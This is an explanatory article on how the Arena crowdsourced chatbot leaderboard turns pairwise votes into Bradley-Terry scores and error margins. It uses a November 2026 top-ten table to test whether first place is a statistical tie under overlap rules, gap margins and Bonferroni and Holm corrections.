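# How certain is first place on crowdsourced AI leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena?

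## How votes between chatbots become a ranked list

Crowdsourced leaderboards rank AI models by the votes of people who use them. The best known is Arena, a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read the answers of two unnamed chatbots and pick the better one. Researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley opened it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later took the name LMArena, became a company in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. The site keeps separate rankings for text, web development, search, images and video. On 22 November 2026, the text ranking covered 427 models and used 9,241,799 votes, according to Arena (2026). The image-editing ranking has more votes, with over 29 million by August, according to Mehr News (2026), an Iranian news agency. First place matters commercially because people who buy and finance AI see the list. For instance,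 the bank MUFG Americas reprinted Arena's top 40 as a global ranking in *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026).

Most tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use fixed questions with known answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the site's method, describes two weaknesses of such tests. Fixed questions leave out the open-ended requests that people make in real use, and over time they can leak into the training data of new models, which then do well from memory. Arena's users supply new questions and judge the answers themselves.

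### From prompt to vote

When a user sends a prompt, Arena picks two models and shows their answers next to each other, labelled only A and B. The user can keep chatting with both before voting for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". This exchange is called a battle. Arena's *How It Works* explains that the models' names appear only after the vote. Voters who knew the names might vote for the brand, so a vote counts only if the user cast it while the models were anonymous, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Votes from the side-by-side mode, where users choose the two models themselves, don't count toward the ranking.

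Nobody tells voters what "better" means. Chiang and colleagues thought it too difficult to hold so many people to one grading scheme, so they asked only for a comparison. One person may choose A's letter for its warmer tone and another because it is shorter, but both votes are recorded as a win for A.

Arena filters out battles in which an answer revealed which model wrote it, and since September 2025 it has also removed the votes of users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). The changelog also records that since May 2026 the rankings have included votes from conversations that began as ordinary chats with a single model. Arena turns about a tenth of such chats into battles partway through. It uses only the votes for A or B from these battles, so they yield no ties. Voters in these battles also distorted the data by favouring the answer on the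 left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

To be listed under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a new model must be open to the public in some form, such as downloadable weights or a paid interface for programmers, or its developer must promise public access within two weeks of the score's release. Arena then waits for the rating to stabilize before adding the model, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. Developers may also test unreleased models under code names. If they later release such a model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

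### From votes to scores

The raw material is a long list of results: A beat B, C tied with A, and so on. Sorting models by their share of wins would be unfair to any model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor one number and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two numbers. If a and b are the numbers for models A and B, then

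P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal numbers give each side a 50% chance. The further a rises above b, the closer A's chance gets to 100%.

Arena estimates a and b from the votes by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded results most probable. If there are only two models and A won 60 of 100 battles against B, the best estimate of A's chance of winning is 60%, and the formula gives a − b = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

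Suppose B also won 60 of 100 battles against a third model, C. The difference between A and C must then be 0.81, and the formula predicts that A beats C about 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. This is how Arena can put hundreds of models on one scale when many pairs have few battles or none. But suppose A and C did have 100 battles, and A won only 60. No three numbers can reproduce all three results. Maximum likelihood then gives a compromise, with predicted win rates of about 57% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 63% for A over C. These rates differ from the 60% in the data, but each model's predicted total wins match its actual total, which for A is 120. One number per model may not be enough to describe such data, a separate problem that has consequences for the top ranks.

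The real fit also gives more weight to rare kinds of battles so that models with many votes don't dominate, as LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes. It can account for influences other than the quality of the two models. For battles that grew out of ordinary chats, Arena adds one term for the left-hand position and another for when both models come from the same company. The fit estimates these terms together with the scores, so that the advantage of appearing on the left isn't counted as part of a model's quality. Arena adjusts for the style of answers in the same way. The code is public as LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, but Arena releases only a fraction of the votes, so outsiders can check the method on that fraction but cannot recompute the current list in full.

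The site began with Elo ratings, the chess system that adjusts both players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. In December 2023, LMSYS, the research group then running the site, switched to Bradley-Terry because, according to its *Chatbot Arena* update, it had the full record of battles and most models, unlike chess players, don't change between games.

### What the points mean

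Adding 5 to every model's fitted number would leave the differences between models, and so the predicted win rates, unchanged. Chiang and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting one reference model's number to zero. The fitted numbers are also small and awkward to read. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* multiplies by 400 and adds 1000 to give figures that look like chess ratings. The formula above uses natural logarithms, so the multiplier here is 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and the difference of 0.405 in the example becomes 70 points.

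So a score of 1527 means nothing by itself. Only gaps carry information, and a gap of d points converts into a win rate like this:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in the leader's favor. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, 24 points about 53.5%, and 7 points about 51%. For small gaps, every seven points add about one percentage point to an even chance of winning.

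LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so the "win rate" behind a score includes half of the ties. This pulls the scores of unequal models closer together. If model A has 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties against model B, its win rate is 60% and its lead is 70 points. Without the ties, its win rate would be 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, and its lead would be 89 points.

Arena publishes its text ranking both with and without ties, so the effect of leaving them out can be seen in real data. In mid-November 2026 the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 1526 on 4,273 votes with ties and 1550 on 3,309 votes without them. About 23% of its votes were therefore ties. Leaving ties out widened the gap between first and tenth place from 29 points to 36, but the lead over second place barely changed, from 4 points to 3.

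### The top ten in November 2026

The table below shows the top of Arena's text ranking for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, as reprinted by IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site. The word in brackets after each name is the setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The last column, added here, applies the conversion formula to the gap between each model's score and the leader's.

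| Place | Model | Developer | Score and margin | Votes | Leader's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | Google | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1511 ±6 | 16,158 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1506 ±6 | 18,286 | 53% |
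| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 45,315 | 53% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1503 ±9 | 5,216 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,188 | 53% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1503 ±5 | 22,408 | 53% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 64,074 | 54% |

Arena's own page of 22 November gives the same scores to within a point but no margins, and it lists Neon at 1512 under a different setting, xHigh. The reprints look reliable, because the previous week's top ten in IT之家's weekly ranking of AI models, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), matches Arena's own table of scores, margins and votes line by line.

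The ten models' scores fall within 26 points of each other. The leader would win about 54 of 100 battles against the tenth-place model on average, counting each tie as half a win. Vote counts vary much more than scores. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twenty times as many votes as Carbon, and its margin of error is less than a third as wide.

Little changed in the newer list, for 23 to 29 November. IT之家 again shows Carbon at 1527 ±10 and Argon at 1520 ±5. Argon had gained about 1,700 votes since the previous list, while Carbon's count had fallen from 4,262 to 4,255. The leader has apparently stopped collecting votes, and its margin of error will not narrow unless that changes.

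### What the plus-or-minus sign promises

The margin is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, which Arena now computes with a formula rather than by redrawing the votes at random. Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537 and Argon's from 1515 to 1525.

Arena needs intervals because its votes are a sample. If other people had visited the site in the same weeks with other prompts, the fit would have produced somewhat different scores. Scores do drift as votes arrive. For example, Arena had Neon (High) at 1518 on 18 November, five points above its score in the table. A model's "true" score here is the one it would get from an endless supply of votes with the same mix of users, prompts and opponents. If Arena collected Carbon's votes afresh many times and computed a new interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain Carbon's true score.

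The 95% describes how often the procedure produces an interval that contains the true score. It doesn't mean that Carbon's true score has a 95% chance of lying between 1517 and 1537, because the true score is a fixed number that this particular interval either contains or doesn't. Reading the interval that way is fairly harmless when the votes are all that anyone knows about a model, but less so when someone picked the model because its score was the highest.

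A narrow interval also doesn't mean that voters agree. If the scores of Carbon and Argon were known exactly and Carbon led by 7 points, Argon would still win about 49 of every 100 battles between them.

The margin also doesn't cover errors that more votes of the same kind would repeat. If Arena's visitors like confident answers more than the general public does, another million votes from them will narrow the interval around a score that still reflects their taste. IT之家 similarly warns alongside its tables that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

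Each margin applies to a single score. Arena uses the intervals to print a rank spread beside each position, showing the best and worst places a model could hold, according to Arena's note on ranking. But the 7-point gap between Carbon and Argon has its own uncertainty, which neither the ±10 nor the ±5 measures.

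## How to put an error margin on a top score

The ±10 beside Carbon's score estimates how far that score would move if Arena collected its votes again. Arena has only one set of votes, so it has to infer the movement from that set. The bootstrap redraws votes from the set and refits the scores many times. The sandwich standard error uses a formula to get nearly the same answer.

### Redrawing the votes

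Suppose the record holds a million battles. A bootstrap then goes like this:

1. Draw a million battles at random from the record, putting each one back after drawing it. Some battles come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to the redrawn battles. Every model gets a new number, because a model's score depends on how strong its opponents turn out to be.
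3. Put the new numbers back on the common scale, for instance by setting the reference model to its fixed value again. Without this step the whole list could slide up or down from one round to the next.
4. Repeat the first three steps, say 1,000 times, and keep all the scores.
5. Sort one model's 1,000 scores and cut off the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The range that remains is its 95% interval.

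In the earlier example, model A won 60 of 100 battles against B, which put A 70 points ahead. In about 95% of the redrawn sets, A wins between 50 and 69 battles. Those win counts correspond to leads of 0 and 139 points, which are the ends of the interval. Because the interval reaches down to 0, 100 battles are barely enough to show that A is the better model.

Chiang and colleagues used a variant called the pivot bootstrap, which flips the interval around the original score. If redrawn scores tend to be far above the original, the original may be far above the true score, so the interval should extend farther below the original score than above it. In the example, this changes little, giving an interval of 2 to 141.

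The bootstrap doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be right. But it treats every battle as a separate draw from the same pool of users, prompts and pairings, which isn't true if some people vote hundreds of times. It also requires a reasonable number of battles, because a model that wins every battle in a redrawn set gets an infinite score. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this known weakness of maximum likelihood. A model with 4,000 votes that wins about half of its battles won't have this problem.

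The main drawback is computing time, because each round repeats the full fit. In *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, Clayton reported cutting the site's calculation from 19 minutes to 8 seconds. Part of the gain came from drawing a count for each kind of result, such as "A beat B", instead of drawing battles one at a time.

### The sandwich formula

The sandwich formula combines two quantities. The first is the information in the votes, meaning how quickly the fit gets worse as a score moves away from its best value. A battle that a model had a fitted chance p of winning contributes p(1 − p). The second is the scatter of the results around the fit: take each result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie), subtract p, and square the difference. With only two models, the uncertainty of the gap between them is

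variance = (sum of squared differences) / (sum of p(1 − p))²

With many models, the sums become matrices, and the formula multiplies the scatter matrix on both sides by the inverse of the information matrix.

For A's 60 wins in 100 battles, the information is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. The squared differences add up to 60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36, which is also 24. The variance is therefore 24/24², or 1/24. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.204, and multiplying by 173.7 converts it to 35.5 points. A normal curve has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the middle, so the margin is about ±70 points, consistent with the bootstrap result.

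The scatter and the information were equal here because there were no ties and the fit reproduced the result exactly, so the formula reduces to the textbook one, 1 divided by the information. In the example with 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the fitted p is still 0.6 and the information is still 24. But the scatter falls to 19, because a tie counts as 0.5, which is close to 0.6, and so adds little to it. The sandwich margin is therefore ±62 points, while the textbook formula still gives ±70.

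The sandwich also allows for a Bradley-Terry model that doesn't fit, although a mild misfit makes little difference. For the three models whose results no three scores could reproduce, the squared differences average 0.241 in every pairing. The textbook formula would have used 0.245 for two pairings and 0.233 for the third. For Arena, ties and the unequal weights on battles probably matter more.

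When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, an AI model's score is only the best one-number summary of its results. The interval applies to that summary, which may not predict how the AI model does against a particular rival.

Like the bootstrap, the formula assumes that battles are independent. It also assumes enough votes for the errors to follow a normal curve. The number needed depends partly on how evenly the votes are spread. Fang and colleagues explain that proofs for large fields of competitors typically require some balance, because competitors with few comparisons can slow the convergence of the others' estimates. Nobody has a simple threshold for how many votes are enough on a leaderboard where one top-ten model has twenty times as many as another.

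### How the two compare

Chiang and colleagues compared both methods by replaying 213,576 of the site's past votes. With few votes, the sandwich intervals were wider than the bootstrap ones but steadier. With many votes, they were slightly narrower, so the team chose the sandwich method, although the two sets of intervals often looked identical.

Nobody knows the true scores behind real votes, so a replay can't show whether 95% intervals contain the true score 95% of the time. The team therefore also ran a simulation in which they gave each imaginary model a random true score, generated votes from those scores, computed the intervals and counted how many contained the true score. They did this 20 times for each setting, varying the number of votes and the number of models. The share of intervals that contained the true score centred on the target however many models there were. The intervals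 got wider as the number of models grew, as expected when the same number of votes is spread over more models. In a second simulation, bootstrap and sandwich intervals had almost identical widths.

This is decent evidence that the formula and the code work, but weaker evidence about the real site. The simulated votes came from the Bradley-Terry model, so the simulation never tested what happens when that model doesn't fit, which is the main reason to use the sandwich. The strengths lay between 0 and 1 on the natural scale, so no two AI models were more than 174 points apart, although the team reports similar results with other distributions. The simulation also had only 20 runs. A single AI model's 95% interval should miss about once in 20 runs, so no misses or two misses would be unremarkable, though averaging over many AI models makes the check less noisy.

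### What Arena uses now

The site's first margins, in 2023, showed how much Elo scores varied with the order of the games, when they should have shown how much the scores depended on who happened to vote. LMSYS shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders, ran Elo on each, and took both the scores and the intervals from the results, so every run used exactly the same votes. Chiang and colleagues later called these intervals too wide. When they switched to Bradley-Terry scores with a bootstrap, the intervals got narrower, and newly added models with few votes had visibly wider intervals than the rest.

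The 2024 paper chose the sandwich, but the public leaderboard kept using the bootstrap until July 2025. Arena then switched to a direct formula based on the central limit theorem for M-estimators, which are estimates found by minimizing a sum over the data, as maximum likelihood does. The variance in that theorem is the sandwich. Arena gave computing time as the reason for the switch, and in a comparison the results agreed very closely with the bootstrap's. Published margins widened with that update because it also introduced new weights on the battles.

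The open code of LMArena's Arena-Rank is consistent with this account. Its sample output lists a variance for every model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the variance is 10.85. Its square root is 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.46, exactly the distance from the model's score of 1124.07 to either end of its interval. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), who adapted the code for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, also describe it as computing scores, their variances and covariances, and intervals from the normal curve.

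As far as outsiders can tell, Arena-Rank is also the current method. Arena's April 2026 policy names it as the ranking pipeline, and its changelog up to late October 2026 lists no later change to how the intervals are computed.

### A margin from the vote count alone

For models of similar strength, anyone can estimate the margin without the code. If a model has n battles against opponents about as strong as it is, it wins about half of them. The standard error of its share of wins is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is its probability of winning a battle. When p is 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√n.

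To turn this into points, divide by how fast the chance of winning rises with the score. On the natural scale that rate is also p(1 − p), or 0.25, which gives a standard error of 2/√n. Multiplying by 173.7 for the Arena scale and by 1.96 for a 95% interval gives

margin ≈ 681 / √n

Carbon has 4,262 votes. The square root of that is about 65, so the estimated margin is 10.4 points. The earlier conversion of seven points to one percentage point gives about the same margin, because Carbon's share of wins is uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points either way, and 1.5 times seven is a little over ten.

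The number 681 works because the information from each battle falls slowly at first as the models' scores move apart. With a 100-point lead, p(1 − p) is still 0.23 and the constant rises only to about 709. Against an opponent 400 points weaker, the stronger model wins ten times out of eleven, so each result provides little information and the constant rises to about 1,185.

The table compares the rule with the margins in IT之家's tables for 16 to 22 November 2026, including some from Arena's other rankings.

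| Ranking | Model | Votes | 681/√votes | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 4,262 | 10.4 | 10 |
| Text | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 5,555 | 9.1 | 9 |
| Text | Muse Wonder (Max) | 16,158 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Text | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 27,193 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 64,074 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Text | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 84,188 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Web development | Claude Fable 5.2 (xHigh) | 2,042 | 15.1 | 16 |
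| Image generation | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 73,040 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Video | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1,714 | 16.4 | 16 |
| Video | Dreamina Seedance 2.0 | 72,137 | 2.5 | 8 |

The rule is accurate to about a point for models with a few thousand votes, which are often the new models whose first places make the news. For models with tens of thousands of votes, it underestimates the margin by about a point in the text ranking and by a factor of three for Seedance in the video ranking. Something other than the model's own vote count must be making those margins larger.

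### Why the published margins are larger

Rounding explains a little, because Arena prints whole numbers. A printed ±3 can be anything from 2.5 to 3.5, so Opus 4.6 may miss the rule by only 0.2 points.

Ties reduce the estimated margin because, if a tie counts as half a win, a tie between equal models matches the prediction exactly and adds no scatter. Carbon's 23% share of ties lowers the constant from 681 to about 597 and its estimated margin from 10.4 to 9.1. The published ±10 seemed to match the earlier estimate, but it is wider than this one, and the difference is unexplained.

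Several things could fill the gap:

- The rule treats the opponents' scores as known. They are estimates too, and some of their error passes into the score of every model that fought them.
- Not all pairings are equally common. Arena shows a public model more often when its score is high or its interval is wide, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*. The weights that correct for this waste some of the votes. If half of a model's battles count three times as much as the other half, 1,000 battles carry only as much information as 800 equally weighted ones, and the margin grows by 12%.
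- The fit also has to estimate the effects of style, position and company. If voters like long answers and a model writes long answers, the fit must divide the credit between the two, and any doubt about the division adds to the doubt about the score.

Arena notes that since August 2025 its vote counts have included battles against models that are no longer listed. Those battles help determine a model's score, so they belong in n.

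The size of the extra errors can be estimated from the published margins. Independent errors combine by adding their squares. The estimate here combines the tie-adjusted rule, assuming the same share of ties for every model, with an error of 3 points that doesn't shrink as a model gets more votes. The result rounds to the published margin for eight of the top ten models in the text ranking and is one point off for the other two. The 3 points are a fit by eye, not a figure that Arena publishes, but they suggest that for a text model with 80,000 votes, more of the margin comes from the rest of the system than from the model's own battles. In the video ranking, the extra error would have to be 7 or 8 points.

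### How the zero point changes a margin

Part of that extra error may come from the choice of zero point for the scale. We can estimate only the gaps between models, so a margin on a single score is a margin on the gap between that model and the zero point.

Suppose models A, B and R are equally strong and each pair has fought 1,000 battles without ties. If we fix R's score at 1000, the margin is ±17.6 for A, ±17.6 for B and ±0 for R. R's margin is zero only because its score is fixed, and the margins for A and B include all the uncertainty about R. If we instead fix the average of the three scores at 1000, the same votes give each model a margin of ±10.2.

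With hundreds of models, the effect is smaller but doesn't vanish. If all models are equally strong and have the same number of votes, fixing one reference model makes the other models' margins about 1.4 times as wide as fixing the average does. A reference model with few votes makes them wider still. Fang and colleagues cite a recommendation to fix the average because this keeps the variance as small as possible.

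Arena-Rank seems to center its scores on an average of 1000, since the 45 scores that Neuhof and Benjamini computed with their version of the code average exactly that. The zero point therefore depends on which models are in the list. Their analysis and LMArena's sample output use the same public set of votes, but Neuhof and Benjamini kept only models with more than 2,000 battles. All eight of the leading models that appear in both lists score 2 to 3.3 points higher in theirs. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 changed much less, from 44.7 points to 43.8.

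The margin on the difference between two models doesn't have this problem, because moving the zero point doesn't change the gap. In the example with A, B and R, the margin on the gap between A and B is ±17.6 whether R or the average is fixed. But anyone who adds or compares the two printed margins will get a different impression of that gap depending on where the zero is.

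## How to decide whether first place is a tie

In Arena's November table, Carbon leads Argon by 7 points and Neon by 14. Three common ways to check such a lead are to see whether the two models' intervals overlap, to calculate a margin of error for the gap itself, and to widen that margin to account for the leader's many rivals. All three show a tie between Carbon and Argon, but they give different results for Neon.

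### Overlapping intervals and the rank spread

Under the overlap rule, two models tie if their intervals share any value. For the week of 16 to 22 November, Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537, Argon's from 1515 to 1525 and Neon's from 1504 to 1522, so Argon and Neon both tie with Carbon. Meta's Muse Wonder also ties with Carbon, because its interval ends at 1517, where Carbon's begins. The other six models in the top ten do not, because their intervals end at 1512 or lower.

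*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this rule as part of Arena's method and says that models with overlapping intervals are "considered statistically indistinguishable". IT之家 prints a similar note with its tables, and the previous week it called Carbon and Argon joint first.

Arena's rank spread turns the overlaps into a best and a worst rank. LMArena defines them for a model M as follows:

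- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above M's upper end
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above M's lower end

The word "other" is missing from the published definition. Every model's upper end is above its own lower end, so a literal count would include the model itself and make its worst rank one too high. The spreads that Arena prints leave the model itself out.

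M's best rank is where it would place if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. Its worst rank is where it would place in the reverse case. Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537. No interval starts above 1537, so Carbon's best rank is 1. Only the intervals of Argon and Neon reach above 1517, so its worst rank is 3. Argon's interval starts at 1515, and those of Carbon, Neon and Muse Wonder all reach above that, so its spread is 1 to 4. Neon could also be first, but its interval starts at 1504 and those of all nine other models in the top ten reach higher, so its worst rank is at least 10.

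Spreads worked out by hand can be off by one because the printed figures are whole numbers. In Arena's mid-November table, Argon's interval started at 1517 and Muse Wonder's ended at 1517. The printed figures give Argon a spread of 1 to 2, but Arena published 1 to 3. In the later table, Carbon's worst rank might likewise be 4.

LMArena also writes that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. This test is looser than checking whether their score intervals overlap, and it can mislead. In the mid-November table, Carbon had a rank spread of 1 to 3 and Claude Opus 5.5, in fourth place, had 3 to 10, so both spreads included rank 3. But Carbon's score interval started at 1516 and Opus 5.5's ended at 1513, so the intervals didn't overlap and Carbon was ahead by that test. The rank spreads overlapped because each model could be third under some combination of true scores, though not the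 same one. It's safer to compare the score intervals.

### A margin on the gap

The overlap rule is too cautious for comparing two models. Carbon and Neon overlap only because Carbon's true score might be near the bottom of its interval and Neon's near the top of its own. Either could happen, but both together are less likely. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

margin on the gap = √(margin of A² + margin of B²)

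For Carbon and Neon this gives √(100 + 81), or about 13.5, so the gap is 14 ± 13.5, or 0.5 to 27.5. That range excludes zero, so the difference is significant at the 5% level in a single test, even though the models' individual intervals overlap by 5 points. For Carbon and Argon the gap is 7 ± 11.2, or about −4 to 18. That range includes zero, so the difference isn't significant.

That doesn't show that Carbon and Argon are equally good. If they were, a gap of 7 points or more in either direction would turn up about 22% of the time. With no other evidence, the chance that Carbon is better is roughly 89%. That figure is somewhat too high, because a model that people single out for its high score has probably had some luck. But Carbon is still the better guess for a reader who has to name one of the two.

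Researchers in other fields know the difference between the two rules well. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, on surveys of maternal and child health, explains that two estimates differ significantly if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and may still differ significantly if they do. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists "overlap means no significant difference" as a false reading.

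*Contrasting Diversity Values* measured how cautious the overlap rule is. In 10,000 simulated comparisons of samples with equal true means, the 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, so the rule gave a false alarm about once in 200 comparisons, while a 5% test allows one in 20. Intervals at the 84% level came closest to matching a 5% test. Using 84% intervals on a leaderboard means shrinking every printed margin by nearly 30% before checking for overlap. Carbon's interval would then start at about 1519.8, just above the end of Neon's at about 1519.5.

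The formula for the gap assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, but in Arena scores they aren't quite. In the earlier example of three equally strong models, the true margin on the gap between A and B was ±17.6. The formula gives ±24.9 if the scale is fixed on the third model and ±14.4 if it is fixed on the average. This distortion mostly disappears when hundreds of models share a scale fixed on their average.

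Models that write in similar styles may also share some error from Arena's style adjustment, which cancels out of the gap between their scores. If the 3 points of extra error estimated earlier were identical for Carbon and Argon, the margin on their gap would fall from 11.2 to 10.3, still well above 7. An exact margin requires the covariance of the two scores, which the public code computes but the leaderboard doesn't show.

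Carbon's separation from Neon is much more fragile. If their printed margins of 10 and 9 were rounded from 10.4 and 9.4, the margin on the gap would be 14.0.

### Allowing for the number of rivals

Carbon has nine rivals in the top ten alone. If all ten models were equally good and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 37%. A multiplicity correction makes each test stricter to keep that chance at 5%.

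The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With nine tests, each one gets about 0.56%, which makes every margin about 41% wider. The table applies it to the scores from 16 to 22 November.

| Rival | Carbon's lead | Do the intervals overlap? | Margin for a single test | Margin for nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7 | yes | 11.2 | 15.8 |
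| Gemini 4 Neon | 14 | yes | 13.5 | 19.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 16 | they touch | 11.7 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | no | 11.7 | 16.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23 | no | 10.8 | 15.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 24 | no | 13.5 | 19.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | no | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 24 | no | 11.2 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | no | 10.8 | 15.2 |

With the wider margins Neon is tied with Carbon again, and so, by half a point, is Muse Wonder.

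Holm's procedure gives the same protection and rules out more rivals. It first tests the clearest difference against the Bonferroni limit of 5% divided by nine. If that passes, it tests the next against 5% divided by eight, and so on until one fails. Carbon's leads over the six Anthropic models pass easily. A lead as large as the one over Muse Wonder would arise by chance about 0.7% of the time, which is below the limit for that step, 1.7% (5% divided by three). For Neon the chance is 4.1%, above the next limit of 2.5%, so the procedure stops and Carbon shares first place with Argon and Neon.

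Nine rivals is an arbitrary number, since Arena lists 427 models. A Bonferroni correction for all 426 rivals would nearly double the single-test margins, and even Opus 5.5, 21 points behind, would be tied with Carbon. Holm's procedure still gives the same answer, because nearly all of the extra rivals are so far behind that it finds their gaps significant early on, leaving the same few close comparisons at the end.

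Someone who only wants to know whether one model is the sole leader, rather than which models share first place, may not need to correct for multiple tests. Suppose they pick Carbon before seeing any votes and will declare it the sole leader only if it beats every rival in separate, uncorrected tests. If some rival is really as good or better, they can wrongly declare Carbon the leader only if the test against that rival gives the wrong result, and running the other tests doesn't make that more likely. But Carbon fails even the uncorrected test against Argon, so nobody could declare it the sole leader from this table.

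### What the published ranks guarantee

The best rank in Arena's spread is calculated the same way as the "approximate ranking" in the 2024 paper by Chiang and colleagues. They defined a model's true rank as 1 plus the number of models with higher true scores, so two models tied for best are both first. Their approximate ranking is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to place no model on the list below its true rank.

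If every true score lies inside its interval, a rival whose whole interval is above M's must have a higher true score than M. The count therefore includes only models that are better than M, so M's published rank can't be worse than its true rank. Reversing the comparison gives a second ranking in which, with the same confidence, no model's rank is better than its true rank.

The argument holds only if every interval contains its model's true score. Among 427 ordinary 95% intervals, about 21 will miss on average, and one miss can shift the ranks of many other models. Chiang and colleagues therefore wrote that the ranking "technically" requires simultaneous intervals, which contain all the true scores 95% of the time.

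The team built its corrected intervals from a chi-squared distribution, which made them much wider. The margins would be about twice as wide for ten models, four times for 50 and eleven times for 427, so Carbon's ±10 would become about ±110. A Bonferroni correction over the same 427 intervals would only double the margins, so much of that width comes from the chi-squared method. Because the corrected intervals are more conservative, the team reported uncorrected ones as well.

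LMArena kept its ordinary intervals when it introduced the rank spread, so the published spreads don't carry the guarantee from the paper. The overlap rule partly makes up for this because it is cautious. When two models have equal margins, their intervals separate only if the gap between their scores is at least 1.41 times the single-test margin. By coincidence, a Bonferroni correction for nine tests would require almost exactly the same gap.

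Statisticians have proposed several ways to get valid ranks without such wide intervals. One, which *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) borrows from earlier work, keeps an ordinary interval for the model of interest and widens only its rivals' intervals before counting. More recent papers work directly with the gaps between models. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a range of ranks for one chosen model requires only the gaps between that model and the rest, while ranges for all models at once require the gaps between every pair. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) certifies a model as one of the top k if its worst rank is k or better. Carbon would not be certified first by that standard, because Holm's procedure gives it a worst rank of 3.

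### Corrected ranks on real votes

Neuhof and Benjamini scored 45 models from about 140,000 public votes and compared Arena's rank spreads with spreads corrected for multiple comparisons. To get each model's corrected spread, they tested the score gaps between models with Holm's procedure and counted the significant differences. The corrected spread matched Arena's for 23 models, was wider for 21, and was narrower for one, Magistral Medium, which was in last place.

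The top ten ranges were all identical. Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place, with a range of 1 to 1. Its 44-point lead over o3 has a margin of only about 9 points by the formula for gaps. The next six models were within 13 points of each other, and any of them could have been second.

So the overlap rule did well at the top of that list but was often too optimistic in the middle. A likely reason is that Holm's procedure quickly settles most of a leading model's comparisons, which leaves few close ones to correct for. A model in the middle has many rivals on both sides, and when the procedure tests which rivals are better, all the plainly worse ones still count toward the correction.

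Neuhof and Benjamini's guarantee covers each model separately, and they caution that this isn't enough for someone who picks a model after seeing the ranking. Most people who ask about first place pick the model that way.

They also tested the shortcut of ranking the models in every bootstrap round and reporting the middle 95% of each model's ranks. In a separate simulation that scored models on common tasks rather than in battles, these ranges contained the true ranks about 98% of the time when no models were truly tied. With true ties, the ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, while their own method stayed at 98%.

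Part of the failure comes from a strict definition of a tie. If three models are exactly tied for first, Neuhof and Benjamini require each model's range to include ranks 1, 2 and 3, whereas Chiang and colleagues would rank all three first. But the shortcut also has a real weakness, because it redraws votes from the original ones. A model that came out ahead of its equals by chance therefore tends to stay ahead in most rounds.

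### Checking the table every week

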